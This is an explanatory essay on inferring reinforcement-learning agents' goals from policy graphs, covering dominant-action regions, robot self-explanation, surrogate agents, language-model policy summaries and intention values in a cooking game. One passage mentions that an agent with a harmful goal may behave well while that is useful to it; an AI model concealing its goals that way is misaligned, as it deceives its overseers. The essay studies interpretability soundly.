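# Inferring an agent's goals from the states in which an action is most probable

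## Policies, policy graphs and three meanings of "most probable"

Goal inference is the attempt to work out the goals of a person, animal, robot or computer program from its behaviour. Philosophers, psychologists and economists worked on the problem long before computer scientists did. It matters in artificial intelligence because many programs learn their behaviour from data or from trial and error, so even their developers cannot identify a goal by reading the code. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, write that no established method exists for reliably attributing goals to such systems.

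One common approach is to record the situations an agent meets and the actions it takes, list the situations in which it most often takes a particular action, and infer a goal from that list. For example, a robot that reaches for a part whenever it is empty-handed beside the parts bin seems to have the goal of getting a part. Much can go wrong in inferring the goal from the list, but the list itself is also ambiguous, because "the situations in which it most often does this" can mean several different things.

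### A traffic light and four moves

*Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy example small enough to work through completely. An agent at a traffic light goes up, left, down or right at each step. The light is yellow 50% of the time, red 45% and green 5%, and the agent's moves don't affect the next colour. The agent gets a reward for going up on green, a penalty for going up on red, and nothing otherwise. It always goes left on yellow and up on green. On red it picks left, down or right with equal probability.

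The colour of the light is the *state*, the situation the agent is in, and each move is an *action*. The agent's *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. Here π(left|yellow) = 1, π(down|red) = 1/3 and π(up|red) = 0. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state or action. In this example it could give +1 for up on green, −1 for up on red and 0 for everything else. States, actions, rewards and the probabilities of passing from one state to the next make up a *Markov decision process* (MDP), the standard model of an agent's world. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

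Researchers usually model an agent as maximising the long-run sum of its rewards. This agent does so perfectly, since it collects every available reward and never incurs the penalty. Many other agents would do equally well, because on yellow an agent could move in any direction without reducing its total reward.

### Building a policy graph

An outside observer sees neither the policy nor the reward function, only a record of states and actions. A *policy graph* turns that record into estimates. The method goes back to Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, who wanted robots to be able to describe their own behaviour to human co-workers. Domènech i Vila, Gnatyshak and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment*, set out the formal version. Each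 node is a state s and stores how often that state occurs, P(s). Each edge runs from a state s to a following state s′, carries an action a as its label, and stores the probability P(s′, a|s). Both come from counting:

P(s) = N(s) / N  and  P(s′, a|s) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s)

where N is the number of recorded steps, N(s) the number that began in state s, and N(s, a, s′) the number in which the agent took action a in s and ended up in s′. The edges leaving a node add up to 1. Summing those that share an action gives back an estimate of π(a|s).

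A record of 1,000 steps at the traffic light would contain about 450 on red, and the agent would go left in about 150 of those. Half of the 150 would lead to a yellow light, so the edge from red to yellow labeled "left" gets 75/450, or one sixth. No edge labeled "up" leaves the red node.

Most environments must be simplified before a policy graph can be built. A *discretiser* turns detailed states into a small set of states described by *predicates*, true-or-false statements such as "the robot holds a part". Take a cart that must keep a pole balanced upright. Its raw state is four continuous numbers, for the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation speed, and no exact combination is likely to occur twice. Domènech i Vila and colleagues replace the numbers with predicates such as "the pole is falling to the left" and "the cart is near the middle", so that states recur often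 enough to be counted. People normally write these predicates by hand. If they use too few, the graph lumps together states in which the agent behaves differently, but if they use too many, most states hardly ever occur. For example, ten descriptors for a cooperative cooking game, each with between four and eight possible values, allow 37,324,800 states.

One way to check a policy graph is to build a *surrogate agent*, which acts by the graph alone, and compare its performance with the original's. Domènech i Vila and colleagues report that on the cart and pole, the original succeeded in 78.65% of runs and the surrogate in 78.16%. However, the correlation between the two agents' average cart movement was only 0.26. The surrogate succeeded about as often while moving the cart noticeably differently, so similar success rates are weak evidence that the graph has captured the agent's choices.

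The same construction has been applied to much larger systems. In *Behavior Graphs*, Bauer, Thumm and colleagues (2026) use it on robot arms, with nodes that stand for stretches of similar behaviour, found by a clustering algorithm, instead of predicates. They point out that these edge probabilities assume the Markov property, and that it is not always clear whether the assumption holds. If the traffic-light agent went down on red only after two yellows in a row, the graph would average over the different histories and show only a fixed probability of going down. For agents built on language models, *GraphACM* (2026) deals with the problem by including information from earlier in the run in the state, since the same screen or message can mean something different to an agent that has already looked elsewhere.

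Even when an agent is a language model, counting its actions can be a better way to estimate its policy than reading the probabilities it computes for its next word. Arghal and colleagues counted how often their agent took each action over repeated runs, because the next-word probabilities approach 1 once the model has finished reasoning, which hides how often it would choose differently on another run.

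### Three readings of "most probable"

Suppose the graph is accurate and the observer asks in which states "left" is most probable. One answer is the set of states in which the agent goes left more often than it takes any other action. This is the *dominant-action region* of "left". Domènech i Vila and colleagues compute this kind of region when a user asks "When do you perform action a?" Their algorithm finds the most probable action in each state and keeps the states where that action is a.

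The observer might instead mean the state in which π(left|s) is highest. This compares an action's probability across states, whereas dominance compares actions within a state, so the two criteria can select different states. If an agent in state A goes up 40% of the time and left and right 30% each, "up" is dominant in A. If it goes up 45% of the time and left 55% in state B, "up" is more probable in B than in A, but B is outside the dominant-action region for "up".

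Or the question may run backwards: the agent has just gone left, so which state was it probably in? Bayes' rule gives the answer:

P(s|a) = π(a|s) P(s) / P(a)

At the traffic light, P(left) = 1 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 0.45 = 0.65, so P(yellow|left) = 0.5/0.65 = 0.77 and P(red|left) = 0.23.

| Action | States where it beats every other action | State where its probability is highest | Probable state, once the action has been seen |
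|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Green | Green (1) | Green (1) |
| Left | Yellow | Yellow (1) | Yellow (0.77), red (0.23) |
| Down | None | Red (1/3) | Red (1) |

An observer who sees the agent go down can be certain that the light was red, and "down" is more likely under red than under any other light. But it is never strictly the most probable action, because under red it ties with left and right. In a real record, chance would break the tie. If the counts were 153, 149 and 148, red would fall in the region of the action with 153, and an observer who took the list at face value would mistake this chance result for a preference.

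The backward reading depends on the world as well as on the agent. Suppose the policy stays the same, but the light is now red 90% of the time and yellow and green 5% each. Then P(left) = 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.35, and P(red|left) = 0.30/0.35 = 0.86. A left move now usually means the light is red, although the agent still goes left on every yellow and on only a third of reds. To learn about the agent, an observer has to divide out how common each state is.

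All of these answers can change with the discretiser. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues compare two that each allow only two states. Their "smart" discretiser separates green from everything else. A surrogate built on it still goes up on every green and never on red, so it earns full reward. But "left" is now dominant throughout "not green" (0.65/0.95, or 68%), which includes red, where the agent had no preference for left. Their "lousy" discretiser separates red from everything else. In the state "not red" the agent goes left 91% of the time and up 9%, and the dominant-action region of "up", the only action that ever earns a reward, is empty.

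The lousy version nevertheless scores better on action entropy, a common measure of quality. Action entropy is the average number of bits needed to record the agent's next action once the state is known, so lower values mean a more predictable agent. The probabilities above give about 1.15 bits for the smart discretiser and 0.95 for the lousy one. The paper's figures of 0.89 and 0.71 do not follow from its own probabilities, but the order is the same. The lousy version scores better because green is too rare to affect the average much, even though a lot depends on it.

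### Certain moves and missing moves

Even with the three colours kept separate, the list is a poor guide to the agent's goals. Its most striking entry is "left on yellow", which the agent does every time it is on yellow and which makes up half of all its actions. This behaviour serves no goal, because any other move on yellow would have earned the same reward. Perhaps the agent started moving left by accident during training, and nothing in the training changed that.

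On red, by contrast, the agent serves its reward at every step by not going up. The graph shows this only as a missing edge, and a list of the states in which each action is most probable has no entry for an action the agent never takes.

Looking for missing actions instead would not solve the problem, because "up" is also missing on yellow, where going up would carry no penalty. On red the agent uses every move except up, which looks like avoidance, while on yellow it uses only left, which looks like a preference. Only the avoidance reflects a difference in reward, but an observer can't tell this without already knowing the reward function. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues therefore warn against trying to discover an agent's desires from statistics alone. In their method, a person has to propose each desire as a hypothesis that the agent wants to perform a certain action in a certain set of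 states, and then test it with the graph.

### What a claim about a goal asserts

Whether "left on yellow" counts as a goal also depends on what "goal" means, and the literature uses the word in at least four ways.

"Goal" may refer to the reward someone trained the agent on. A claim about the agent's goals is then about its history, and we can check it by reading the training code. In this sense, going up on green was a goal and going left on yellow was not. We learn little from this about what the finished agent is like. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) mentions "reduce training loss" (make fewer errors on the training data) as the obvious candidate for a language model's drive, and adds that a goal this abstract need not be psychological.

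The probability of an action may be a prediction. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we can legitimately ascribe a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. The paper measures how much better one can predict an agent's actions by assuming that it pursues a given reward with some degree of skill, and otherwise acts at random, than by assuming that it acts purely at random. The score is the average gain in the natural logarithm of the predicted probability. A mouse choosing between two directions scores 0.19 if it turns towards the cheese 80% of the time and 0.69 if it always does.

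For the traffic-light agent and its true reward, the same formula gives about 0.20. Green contributes 0.07 and yellow nothing. Red contributes 0.13, because the reward predicts that the agent will avoid going up on red, and red is nine times as common as green. So about two thirds of the evidence for the goal comes from a move the agent avoids. Adding an imaginary reward for going left on yellow would raise the score to about 0.9, since it predicts the agent's behaviour far better. The claim that the agent wants to go left on yellow is thus an excellent prediction of its behaviour but a false account of its training.

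Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that an agent's behaviour often fits both a goal and a more detailed version of it, such as winning a tennis match and winning it by a certain margin. They conclude that measures of this kind show only how well a formal model fits a system. This is a serious objection to trying to identify an agent's one true goal, but a weaker objection to claims that are only about prediction.

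A goal can also be a commitment. In the tradition of the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, as *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) summarises it, an agent keeps a persistent goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or cannot achieve it. Policy-graph researchers measure this commitment as the probability that the agent will go on to fulfil a desire from its current state. Commitment is easiest to see in an agent that can work towards something over several steps, which the traffic-light agent cannot do because none of its actions makes the light turn green sooner.

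Finally, a goal may be something inside the agent that causes its choices. A table with three rows, one for each colour, could generate every move the traffic-light agent makes, but so could a neural network that represents the reward and works out how to get it, and the record of moves would be the same. Arghal and colleagues add that behaviour may not reveal an agent's goal because an agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability, and an agent with a harmful goal may behave well for as long as that is useful to it. They therefore trained small classifiers on a language model's internal activity as it moved through a grid. The classifiers recovered a rough map of the agent's position and the target's, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. A policy graph of the same runs would have recorded only the moves, so it could not have shown whether the model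 used anything like a map to choose them.

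## A robot that answers when it performs an action

The traffic-light agent has only three states, so an observer can list its dominant actions by hand. A factory robot may pass through thousands of states, and a person working beside it needs an answer in words. Hayes and Shah automated the process, from recording the robot to composing the answer.

A co-worker can ask the system "When do you do this?", "What do you do in this situation?" or "Why didn't you do this?" Only the first question yields a list of states.

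### From a log to a sentence

The programmer first marks which functions in the robot's code are actions and which variables describe the robot's situation. Whenever the robot runs one of the marked functions, the system logs the action and the current values of the variables. It then builds a policy graph from the log. To answer "When do you move west?", the system collects the states in which "move west" is the most probable action.

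The region may contain hundreds of states, so the system summarizes them using predicates. Each predicate is a true-or-false test paired with a phrase, such as "I am at a human zone". The system writes each state as a string of ones and zeros, one digit per predicate, and looks for the shortest combination of predicates that separates the region from all other states. It then puts that combination into the template "I [action] when [description]."

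The shortening step uses the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, which engineers also use to simplify electronic circuits. Two predicates are enough to show how it works. Suppose the log of a delivery robot gives these results:

| At a human zone | Holding a part | Most frequent action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | West |
| 1 | 0 | West |
| 0 | 1 | North |
| 0 | 0 | East |

The region for "west" contains the states 11 and 10. They differ only in the second digit, which records whether the robot is holding a part, so the algorithm drops that digit and merges them into 1–, meaning "at a human zone". It can't also drop the first digit, because the description would then include states where the robot goes north or east. A description that can't lose another digit without including states outside the region is called a *prime implicant*. The resulting sentence is "I move west when I am at a human zone". Hayes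 and Shah's delivery robot produced the same sentence from a longer list of predicates.

If the robot also went west in state 01, the algorithm would find two prime implicants, 1– and –1. It would then use a chart to find which of them are essential, as *General Boolean Formula Minimization with QBF Solvers* (2023) explains. Only 1– covers state 10 and only –1 covers 01, so the algorithm would keep both, and the robot would move west when it is "at a human zone or holding a part".

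Real logs usually leave some combinations unseen. The standard algorithm lets a user mark these as "don't care", then includes or excludes each one, whichever gives the shorter description. If 00 had never occurred in the last example, all four combinations could merge and the condition would disappear. The resulting description, "I move west", would be true of every state in the log but only a guess about 00.

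The method also needs much more computation as the number of predicates grows. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) still uses Quine–McCluskey for teams of robots, and gives the algorithm's worst-case complexity as proportional to 3ⁿ/ln n for n predicates. That expression is about 26,000 for ten predicates and about 60 trillion for thirty.

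### Delivery, pole balancing and inspection

Hayes and Shah tried the system on three tasks, with three types of controller. In the first, a robot delivered parts on a 4×4 grid, using a table of values it had learned by trial and error. The system had a log of 250 actions and nine predicates, which allow 512 combinations. The log couldn't have covered even half of these, although many are impossible because the robot can't be in two places at once.

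The second task was balancing a pole on a cart. The controller was a neural network, and ten predicates described the pole and the cart. Two predicates describe the pole as falling to the left or right, two as swinging back towards upright from either side, and one as standing up. The other five give the cart's direction of movement and whether it is far left, far right or near the middle.

In the third task, parts inspection, the robot followed hand-written rules. This is the easiest case to check, because the conditions for each action are in the code and a correct description should recover them.

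Hayes and Shah judged the generated sentences by comparing them with descriptions by human experts. On pole balancing, they had to allow for "the occasional presence of incorrect actions taken" by the trained controller. An expert would naturally describe good balancing, which means pushing the cart towards the side where the pole is falling, but the log also includes the controller's mistakes. If a mistake is the most frequent action in some rarely visited state, that state goes into the region and can change the sentence. A mismatch with the expert's description may therefore mean that the sentence is wrong about the controller, or that it accurately describes a controller that makes mistakes.

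### Why does it move west?

Parts delivery is a good test of inferring a goal from a sentence, because the robot learned from a written reward function against which the inference can be checked. Someone who hears "I move west when I am at a human zone" may well conclude that the robot's goal is to get out of people's way. A penalty for being in a human zone would produce that behaviour, but so would a route that happens to turn west there.

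Suppose a robot has to go two steps north up an aisle to a corner, which is a human zone, then one step west to a workbench. It earns 10 for a delivery and loses 1 per step, for a total of 7. A penalty of 3 for entering the human zone would lower the total to 4, but delivering would still be worthwhile and there is no other way to the bench, so the robot would move as before. Its log, policy graph and sentence would be the same with or without the penalty.

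A second aisle would distinguish the two robots. If that aisle avoids the human zone but takes five steps, the longer route earns 5. The robot with the penalty switches to it because the short route earns only 4, while the robot without the penalty keeps to the short route and earns 7. The evidence of avoidance is at the start of the journey, where the robots choose different aisles. The robot with the penalty may never enter the human zone again, so the log may contain nothing about what it does there.

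The sentence lists only what is true when the robot acts, so it can't establish what the action is meant to bring about. The policy graph records which state follows each action, but the "when" query uses only the frequency of actions at each node. Other systems can include outcomes if they have access to the agent's model. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes 2016 work by Wang and colleagues in which an agent also fills in sentence templates but can justify an action by the reward it expects. An observer with only a log doesn't have that information.

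The question "Why didn't you?" comes a little closer to explaining what an action is for. The co-worker names an action and a state in which the robot did not take it. The system searches the graph for similar states in which that action is the more likely one, and reports which predicates differ. If an inspection robot let a part pass, for example, the answer might be that its camera had not detected it. This helps find faults, which Hayes and Shah wanted non-experts to be able to do. The answer identifies a change that would go with a different action, but it still doesn't explain the action's purpose.

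For teams of robots, Boggess and colleagues add a distinction between conditions that "must" hold and those that "may" be needed. Their robots act without a shared clock, so the record often doesn't show whether task B came before or after task C. In one example, task A must be complete before two agents do task C, and task B may need to be complete too. In a study, 21 participants predicted the robots' behaviour better from these explanations than from a version of Hayes and Shah's method applied to each robot separately. However, "must" is stronger than the evidence, because the recorded runs show only that A always came first, which could be the team's habit rather than a requirement of the task.

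### Copying the pole balancer

Comparison with experts does not show whether a policy graph matches the controller. To test this, Climent, Gnatyshak and Alvarez-Napagao (2021) rebuilt the pole-balancing task in *Applying and Verifying an Explainability Method*. They trained 105 controllers for between 10,000 and 70,000 steps, made a policy graph of each, and built surrogate agents that always took the graph's most frequent action in the current state. This tests dominant-action regions directly because the surrogates only follow them.

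The original ten predicates produced readable sentences, but the surrogates that used them often dropped the pole or ran off the track. Climent and colleagues concluded that the predicates could not describe a pole that leans to one side but stays steady because the cart is moving under it. They added two "stuck" predicates, one for each side, and the surrogates then worked. As printed, the definitions make "stuck" true only if the pole's rotation speed is exactly zero, so the working code presumably allowed some margin.

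After this change, the surrogates succeeded about as often as the originals, in roughly 78% of runs. Climent and colleagues also tested a hybrid that randomly followed either the original or the graph at each step. It succeeded in 72.95% of runs, compared with 5.54% for a hybrid of the original and random moves, which shows that the graph's choices were competent and compatible with the original's.

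The two agents often made different choices, though, which is why their cart movements correlated so weakly. Their effects on the pole correlated more strongly, at 0.55. Even two agents that made the same pushes could have different reasons for them. Success rates also differed for controllers with 10,000 to 40,000 steps of training, where the surrogates succeeded in over 80% of runs and the originals in under 80%. The surrogates always took the most frequent action, which probably filtered out some of the originals' mistakes. That would make them better at balancing the pole but less accurate as descriptions of the originals.

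Rules can also match most of a controller's actions and still perform badly. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, turned textual explanations back into rules and used them to control the cart. Rules from their own clustering method agreed with the original controller on 73.2% of actions. But they kept the pole up for only 17.4% as long as the best result in that environment, since a few wrong pushes at bad moments are enough to drop it.

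Terra and colleagues also tested Hayes and Shah's method, and it produced no explanation for the pole. They had reduced each of the four raw measurements to "high" or "low", which gives 16 combinations, and all 16 appeared among the states for an action, so the minimiser had nothing to exclude. But their version collects every combination in which an action ever occurs, however rarely. The dominant-action rule would assign each combination to only one action, except in ties, so the missing explanation is mainly evidence against the looser rule.

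Another of their comparisons supports the choice of dominance. When several rules applied, they could weight each rule by how often the action followed the condition, or by how often the condition held when the agent took the action. The first weighting, which compares actions within a state, predicted 68.3% of actions correctly across the test environments. The second, which reverses the conditional probability, predicted 60.3%.

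### Letting a program choose the states

All of these results depend on predicates that somebody chose in advance. *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called CAPS that groups similar states automatically, using up to 500 recorded steps, and only then labels each group with predicates supplied by the user. A poor set of predicates can make the labels vague, but it can't change the groups. CAPS forms the groups using the agent's own estimates of how much reward it will collect from each state, which an outside observer would not have.

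CAPS also drops Quine–McCluskey. Liu and colleagues found that Hayes and Shah's labelling often failed on groups of states, apparently because a single exception ruled out a predicate. In pole balancing, it produced no label for one group and only "Cart is moving left" for another. CAPS keeps any predicate that holds in a large enough share of the group, so its label for the second group also describes the pole as upright or swinging back and the cart as near the middle. This label is more informative but may not be true of every state in the group.

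Their main example, Mountain Car, shows again why conditions can mislead. A car in a valley has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill but cannot get there by driving straight at it. The trained car works its way high up the left slope, stops accelerating and lets its momentum carry it across. A list of its actions would include "I don't accelerate when I am high up on the left slope". Someone who didn't know about the flag might think the car was trying to stay on the left.

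CAPS can answer "why not?" questions by experiment. It forces the agent to take a different action in an important state, lets the usual policy continue from there, and reports how long the task then takes and how likely it is to fail. This shows what the original action achieves, which a list of conditions can't show. But someone has to define the task and what counts as failure beforehand, so the experiment measures how an action serves a goal the user already knows.

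In an online study, 70% of participants with a CAPS graph of Mountain Car identified both the car's current state and its next action, compared with 16% for the next best type of graph. (The paper's abstract gives 80% and 10%.) The competing graphs had no written labels, which may explain much of the difference. Participants were also asked only what the car would do next, not what it was trying to achieve.

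### Asking a language model for the goal

A language model can describe an agent's goals without a template, but it may get them from a source other than the agent's behaviour. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo written records of 50 runs and asked it to summarise the agent's policy. Its summaries agreed substantially with those of six experts, and one correctly described an agent as turning towards the nearest key or door. However, the prompt described the agent's task, so the model did not have to infer the goal.

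In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested goals more directly. In their search-and-rescue game, an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims in a grid of 20 rooms. The researchers wrote the agents' rules, so they knew the true goal at every step. "Rescue" agents deal with rubble and victims as soon as they find them, while "Search" agents explore every room first. Both types sometimes take the same action in the same state, so an engineer moving east may be heading for rubble or for an unexplored room.

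Zhang and colleagues trained a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, to imitate each agent. They then gave GPT-4 the questions and answers that led to an action and asked it to explain the action. For comparison, they gave it a sample of raw states and actions instead. An expert checked 20 explanations of each kind. "Goal" in the table means the exact place the agent was heading for, and "intent" means a correct reason for the agent's next action.

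| Agent and situation | Goal correct, tree | Goal correct, raw record | Intent correct, tree | Intent correct, raw record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, distant goal | 75% | 75% | 75% | 55% |
| Rescue, goal one step away | 100% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Rescue, ambiguous action | 85% | 75% | 85% | 70% |
| Search, distant goal | 25% | 5% | 100% | 40% |
| Search, goal one step away | 70% | 95% | 95% | 45% |
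| Search, ambiguous action | 35% | 0% | 95% | 5% |

Averaged over the six rows, the tree version was correct about the goal 65% of the time and the intent 88%, compared with 54% and 48% for the raw record. The tree helps because it shows which facts the action depended on. If its questions are all about unexplored rooms even though rubble is in view, the engineer is probably searching.

In the ambiguous cases, GPT-4 with the raw record named the goal correctly for 75% of Rescue agents and none of the Search agents. It also scored 75% on the Rescue agents with no record of their behaviour. It apparently assumed that an agent in a rescue game would be trying to rescue people.

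A third kind of agent ignored rubble and victims and followed a fixed path. From the raw record, GPT-4 correctly predicted the agent's next action 65% of the time but never gave the right reason. It identified the repeated movement north and south, but not that the route was fixed. The tree version identified the fixed strategy in 80% of cases but correctly predicted only 40% of next actions.

An explanation that describes the tree correctly may still be wrong about the agent. The trees matched the Search engineer's actions only 83% of the time, and Zhang and colleagues warn that such explanations are not guaranteed to reflect how the agent makes its decisions. The 29 people in their user study could not reliably spot false statements in the explanations. Some recognised that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but liked it just as much, because it could have been true of a different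 agent.

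## Two cooks in a video game: from likely actions to desires and intentions

A list of the states in which an agent takes an action leaves out what the agent does next, which is often the best clue to the action's purpose. Picking up a plate suggests a different purpose if the agent then serves soup than if it puts the plate down again. Researchers at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center have extended policy graphs to include these later steps. They developed the method mainly on Overcooked-AI, a research version of a cooperative cooking game.

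Two cooks share a small kitchen and try to deliver as many onion soups as possible in 400 steps. For each soup, they must put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps while it cooks, scoop the soup into a dish and carry it to the service counter. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, stay where it is, or "interact" with whatever is in front of it. The same "interact" action picks up an onion, fills a pot or delivers a soup, so it means little to an observer who doesn't know the state.

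Domènech i Vila and colleagues trained a pair of cooks by trial and error in each of five kitchens. According to their paper, putting an onion in a pot or taking a dish earned 3 points, picking up soup earned 5, and delivering it earned 20. Both cooks received the points, regardless of which one did the work.

Their ten predicates describe what each cook is holding, the state of the pot, the direction of the partner, and the positions of six kinds of object. The position predicates give the next move on the quickest route to an object instead of its coordinates, so "pot: left" means that going left is the fastest way to the pot. This makes the graph easier to read, but it also gives the observer a list of possible destinations, several of which may lie in the same direction. If the pot and the onions are both to the left, a cook going left may be heading for either.

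### When does a cook interact?

The "when" query for "interact" returns a long list of states, including one where the pot is cooking and the dish pile is directly in front of the empty-handed cook. Domènech i Vila and colleagues find "interact" reasonable in this state, because the cook will need a dish once the soup is ready. Most observers would conclude that the cook is preparing to serve.

That conclusion comes mainly from knowing how the game works. Taking a dish earned 3 points by itself, so a cook that had learned only to collect those points would also pick up a dish here. That cook would later put the dish down and reach for another instead of taking it to the pot, but the "when" list doesn't include later steps.

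Even what the cooks were rewarded for is uncertain. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Graphs and Intention*, analyse what appear to be the same cooks, with the same average scores, and write that only delivery earned a reward. If so, the cooks learned to fetch dishes only as a step towards delivery. The recordings alone can't show which account is right.

The "why not" query has similar limits. Domènech i Vila and colleagues asked why a cook holding a dish did not go up. The answer listed similar states in which it does go up, including one where the nearest soup was above it. But in the original state the cook went left. They could not explain this, and acknowledge that it may have been a poor choice.

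### Copies that follow the most probable action

To test their graphs, Domènech i Vila and colleagues recorded 1,500 episodes in each kitchen, built graphs from the recordings, and ran surrogate agents for 500 episodes with different random seeds. *Greedy* graphs keep only the most probable action in each state, while *stochastic* graphs keep every action with its probability, and the surrogate samples from these. If a surrogate reached a state missing from its graph, it used one from the graph that differed in one predicate, or moved at random if there was none.

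| Kitchen | Layout | Original cooks' mean reward | Greedy surrogate | Stochastic surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | One cramped room | 388 | Beats the original | Does not beat it |
| Unident_s | A complete kitchen for each cook | 758 | Beats the original | Does not beat it |
| Random 1 | Narrow corridors | 266 | Fails | Almost matches it |
| Random 0 | Each cook needs items from the other | 395 | Needs the partner's location | Needs the partner's location |
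| Random 3 | Corridors around a long table | 63 | Better with the partner's location | Better with the partner's location |

A greedy copy can beat the original because trained cooks still make some random moves. Suppose a delivery takes ten steps and the cook has a 90% chance of making the right move at each. It gets all ten right in 35% of attempts, while its greedy copy does so every time. The pole-balancing surrogates probably benefited in the same way.

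In a corridor, the less probable move may be essential. Suppose a cook that meets its partner waits 55% of the time and steps aside 45% of the time, so it usually steps aside within two timesteps. Its greedy copy always waits, so if the partner doesn't give way either, both are stuck for the rest of the episode. Something like this may explain the failure in Random 1, where the cooks have to avoid blocking each other.

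The counts don't show whether a less frequent action is a mistake or a necessary part of the behaviour. The split between 55% and 45% might even come from a detail the predicates leave out. Perhaps the cook always steps aside for a partner carrying soup and never otherwise, but the graph doesn't record what the partner is carrying.

Domènech i Vila and colleagues therefore recommend stochastic graphs for explanations, but their "when" query still assigns each state to its most probable action. In the corridor example, the state would appear under "wait", and the list for "step aside" might be empty even though the cooks couldn't work without stepping aside.

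### Desires as hypotheses

People rarely explain an action by listing the conditions under which they do it. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues give the example of a chef who is asked why there is a pot on the hob. The chef will say that it is for pasta carbonara, not that the pot was full of water and the hob was free.

To get explanations of this kind from a policy graph, the 2024 paper by Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues has the observer write down possible desires. Each desire d consists of a set of states S_d and an action a_d that the agent supposedly wants to perform in those states. They wrote three for the kitchen, all with "interact" as the action:

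- To serve, where S_d contains the states in which the cook holds soup and faces the service counter.
- To cook, where the cook holds an onion and faces a partly filled pot.
- To start cooking, where the cook holds an onion and faces an empty pot.

Two sums over the graph give a first check of each desire:

P(s ∈ S_d) = Σ P(s)  and  P(a_d | s ∈ S_d) = Σ P(a_d|s) P(s) / P(s ∈ S_d)

Both sums run over the states in S_d. The first gives the share of time in which the agent has the opportunity, and the second gives how often it takes that opportunity. Suppose a cook faces the counter with soup in 4% of all steps. Its partner is out of the way in 3% of all steps, where the cook delivers with probability 0.9, and close by in the other 1%, where it delivers with probability 0.5. The second sum is then (0.9 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.01) / 0.04 = 0.8. A value near zero would count against the desire, because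 it would mean the agent rarely takes its opportunities.

This check revealed that one cook had learned almost nothing. Researchers had trained it to work with a partner that imitated human players, and the pair earned a mean reward of 102 in Unident_s. But the cook was never in a state where it could fulfil any of the three desires. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues concluded that it was moving at random while its partner did all the work. This could not be seen from the team's score because the cooks share their reward.

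### From desires to intentions

An agent spends little of its time in states where it can fulfil a desire immediately. To interpret the rest of its behaviour, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues calculate the probability that it will go on to fulfil the desire from wherever it is now. This is the *intention value*:

I_d(s) = Σ P(p) × P(a_d | last state of p)

The sum covers every path p through the graph that leads from s to a state in S_d without fulfilling the desire on the way. P(p) is the product of the probabilities along the path's edges.

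For example, suppose a cook holding a dish stands at a pot of finished soup. It scoops up the soup with probability 0.8, then reaches the service counter with probability 0.9, and then delivers the soup with probability 0.95. If no other path fulfils the desire, the intention value at the pot is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.684.

The algorithm works backwards, giving the state at the counter a value of 0.95, then passing 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 to the state before it and 0.8 × 0.855 = 0.684 to the starting state. Working backwards helps with loops, which create infinitely many paths. If the cook also pauses at the pot 10% of the time, it may deliver after any number of pauses, and the value becomes 0.684 × (1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + …) = 0.76. The algorithm stops following a path when its contribution falls below a cut-off, usually 0.0001.

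It also doesn't pass values back through a delivery. Otherwise a cook about to deliver three soups would count three times, and the result would be an expected number of deliveries, which can exceed 1, instead of a probability.

The observer then chooses a *commitment threshold* C and says that the agent has the intention in any state s where I_d(s) is at least C. With C = 0.5, the cook at the pot intends to serve, since 0.684 exceeds C. A more sceptical observer with C = 0.7 would attribute the intention only after the cook had scooped up the soup, when the value rises to 0.855.

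These values can be used to answer three kinds of question. The answer to "What do you intend to do?" lists every desire whose value reaches the threshold. The answer to "Why this action?" gives how much the action is expected to raise an intention value. If the expected change is not positive, the action may still be a gamble, like buying a lottery ticket, and the answer gives the chance of an increase and how large it would be. The answer to "How will you do it?" gives a sequence of actions and the changes they should bring about.

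In an example from the 2025 paper, a cook in Simple holds a dish at a finished pot. The value for serving is 0.505, just above the threshold of 0.5, and interacting with the pot raises the expected value by 0.08. The "how" answer is to scoop up the soup, go right, go down and deliver. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues attribute the low value to the partner, who is standing near the dishes and may be about to fetch one. In that situation, the cook often abandons its own delivery.

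In the 2024 paper, a graph that ignores the partner gives a value of 0.82 for a state whose description is otherwise the same. With a threshold of 0.6, an observer using this graph would therefore say that the cook intended to serve, but an observer using the graph that includes the partner would deny it.

### Two scores for an explanation

A low threshold lets the observer explain more of the agent's behaviour but leads to more forecasting errors. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues measure this trade-off with two scores. One is the share of time the agent spends in states with an attributed intention, which they use as an estimate of how interpretable its behaviour is. The other is the average intention value over those states, weighted by how often each occurs. It estimates how often the agent will fulfil an attributed intention, and so how reliable the explanations are.

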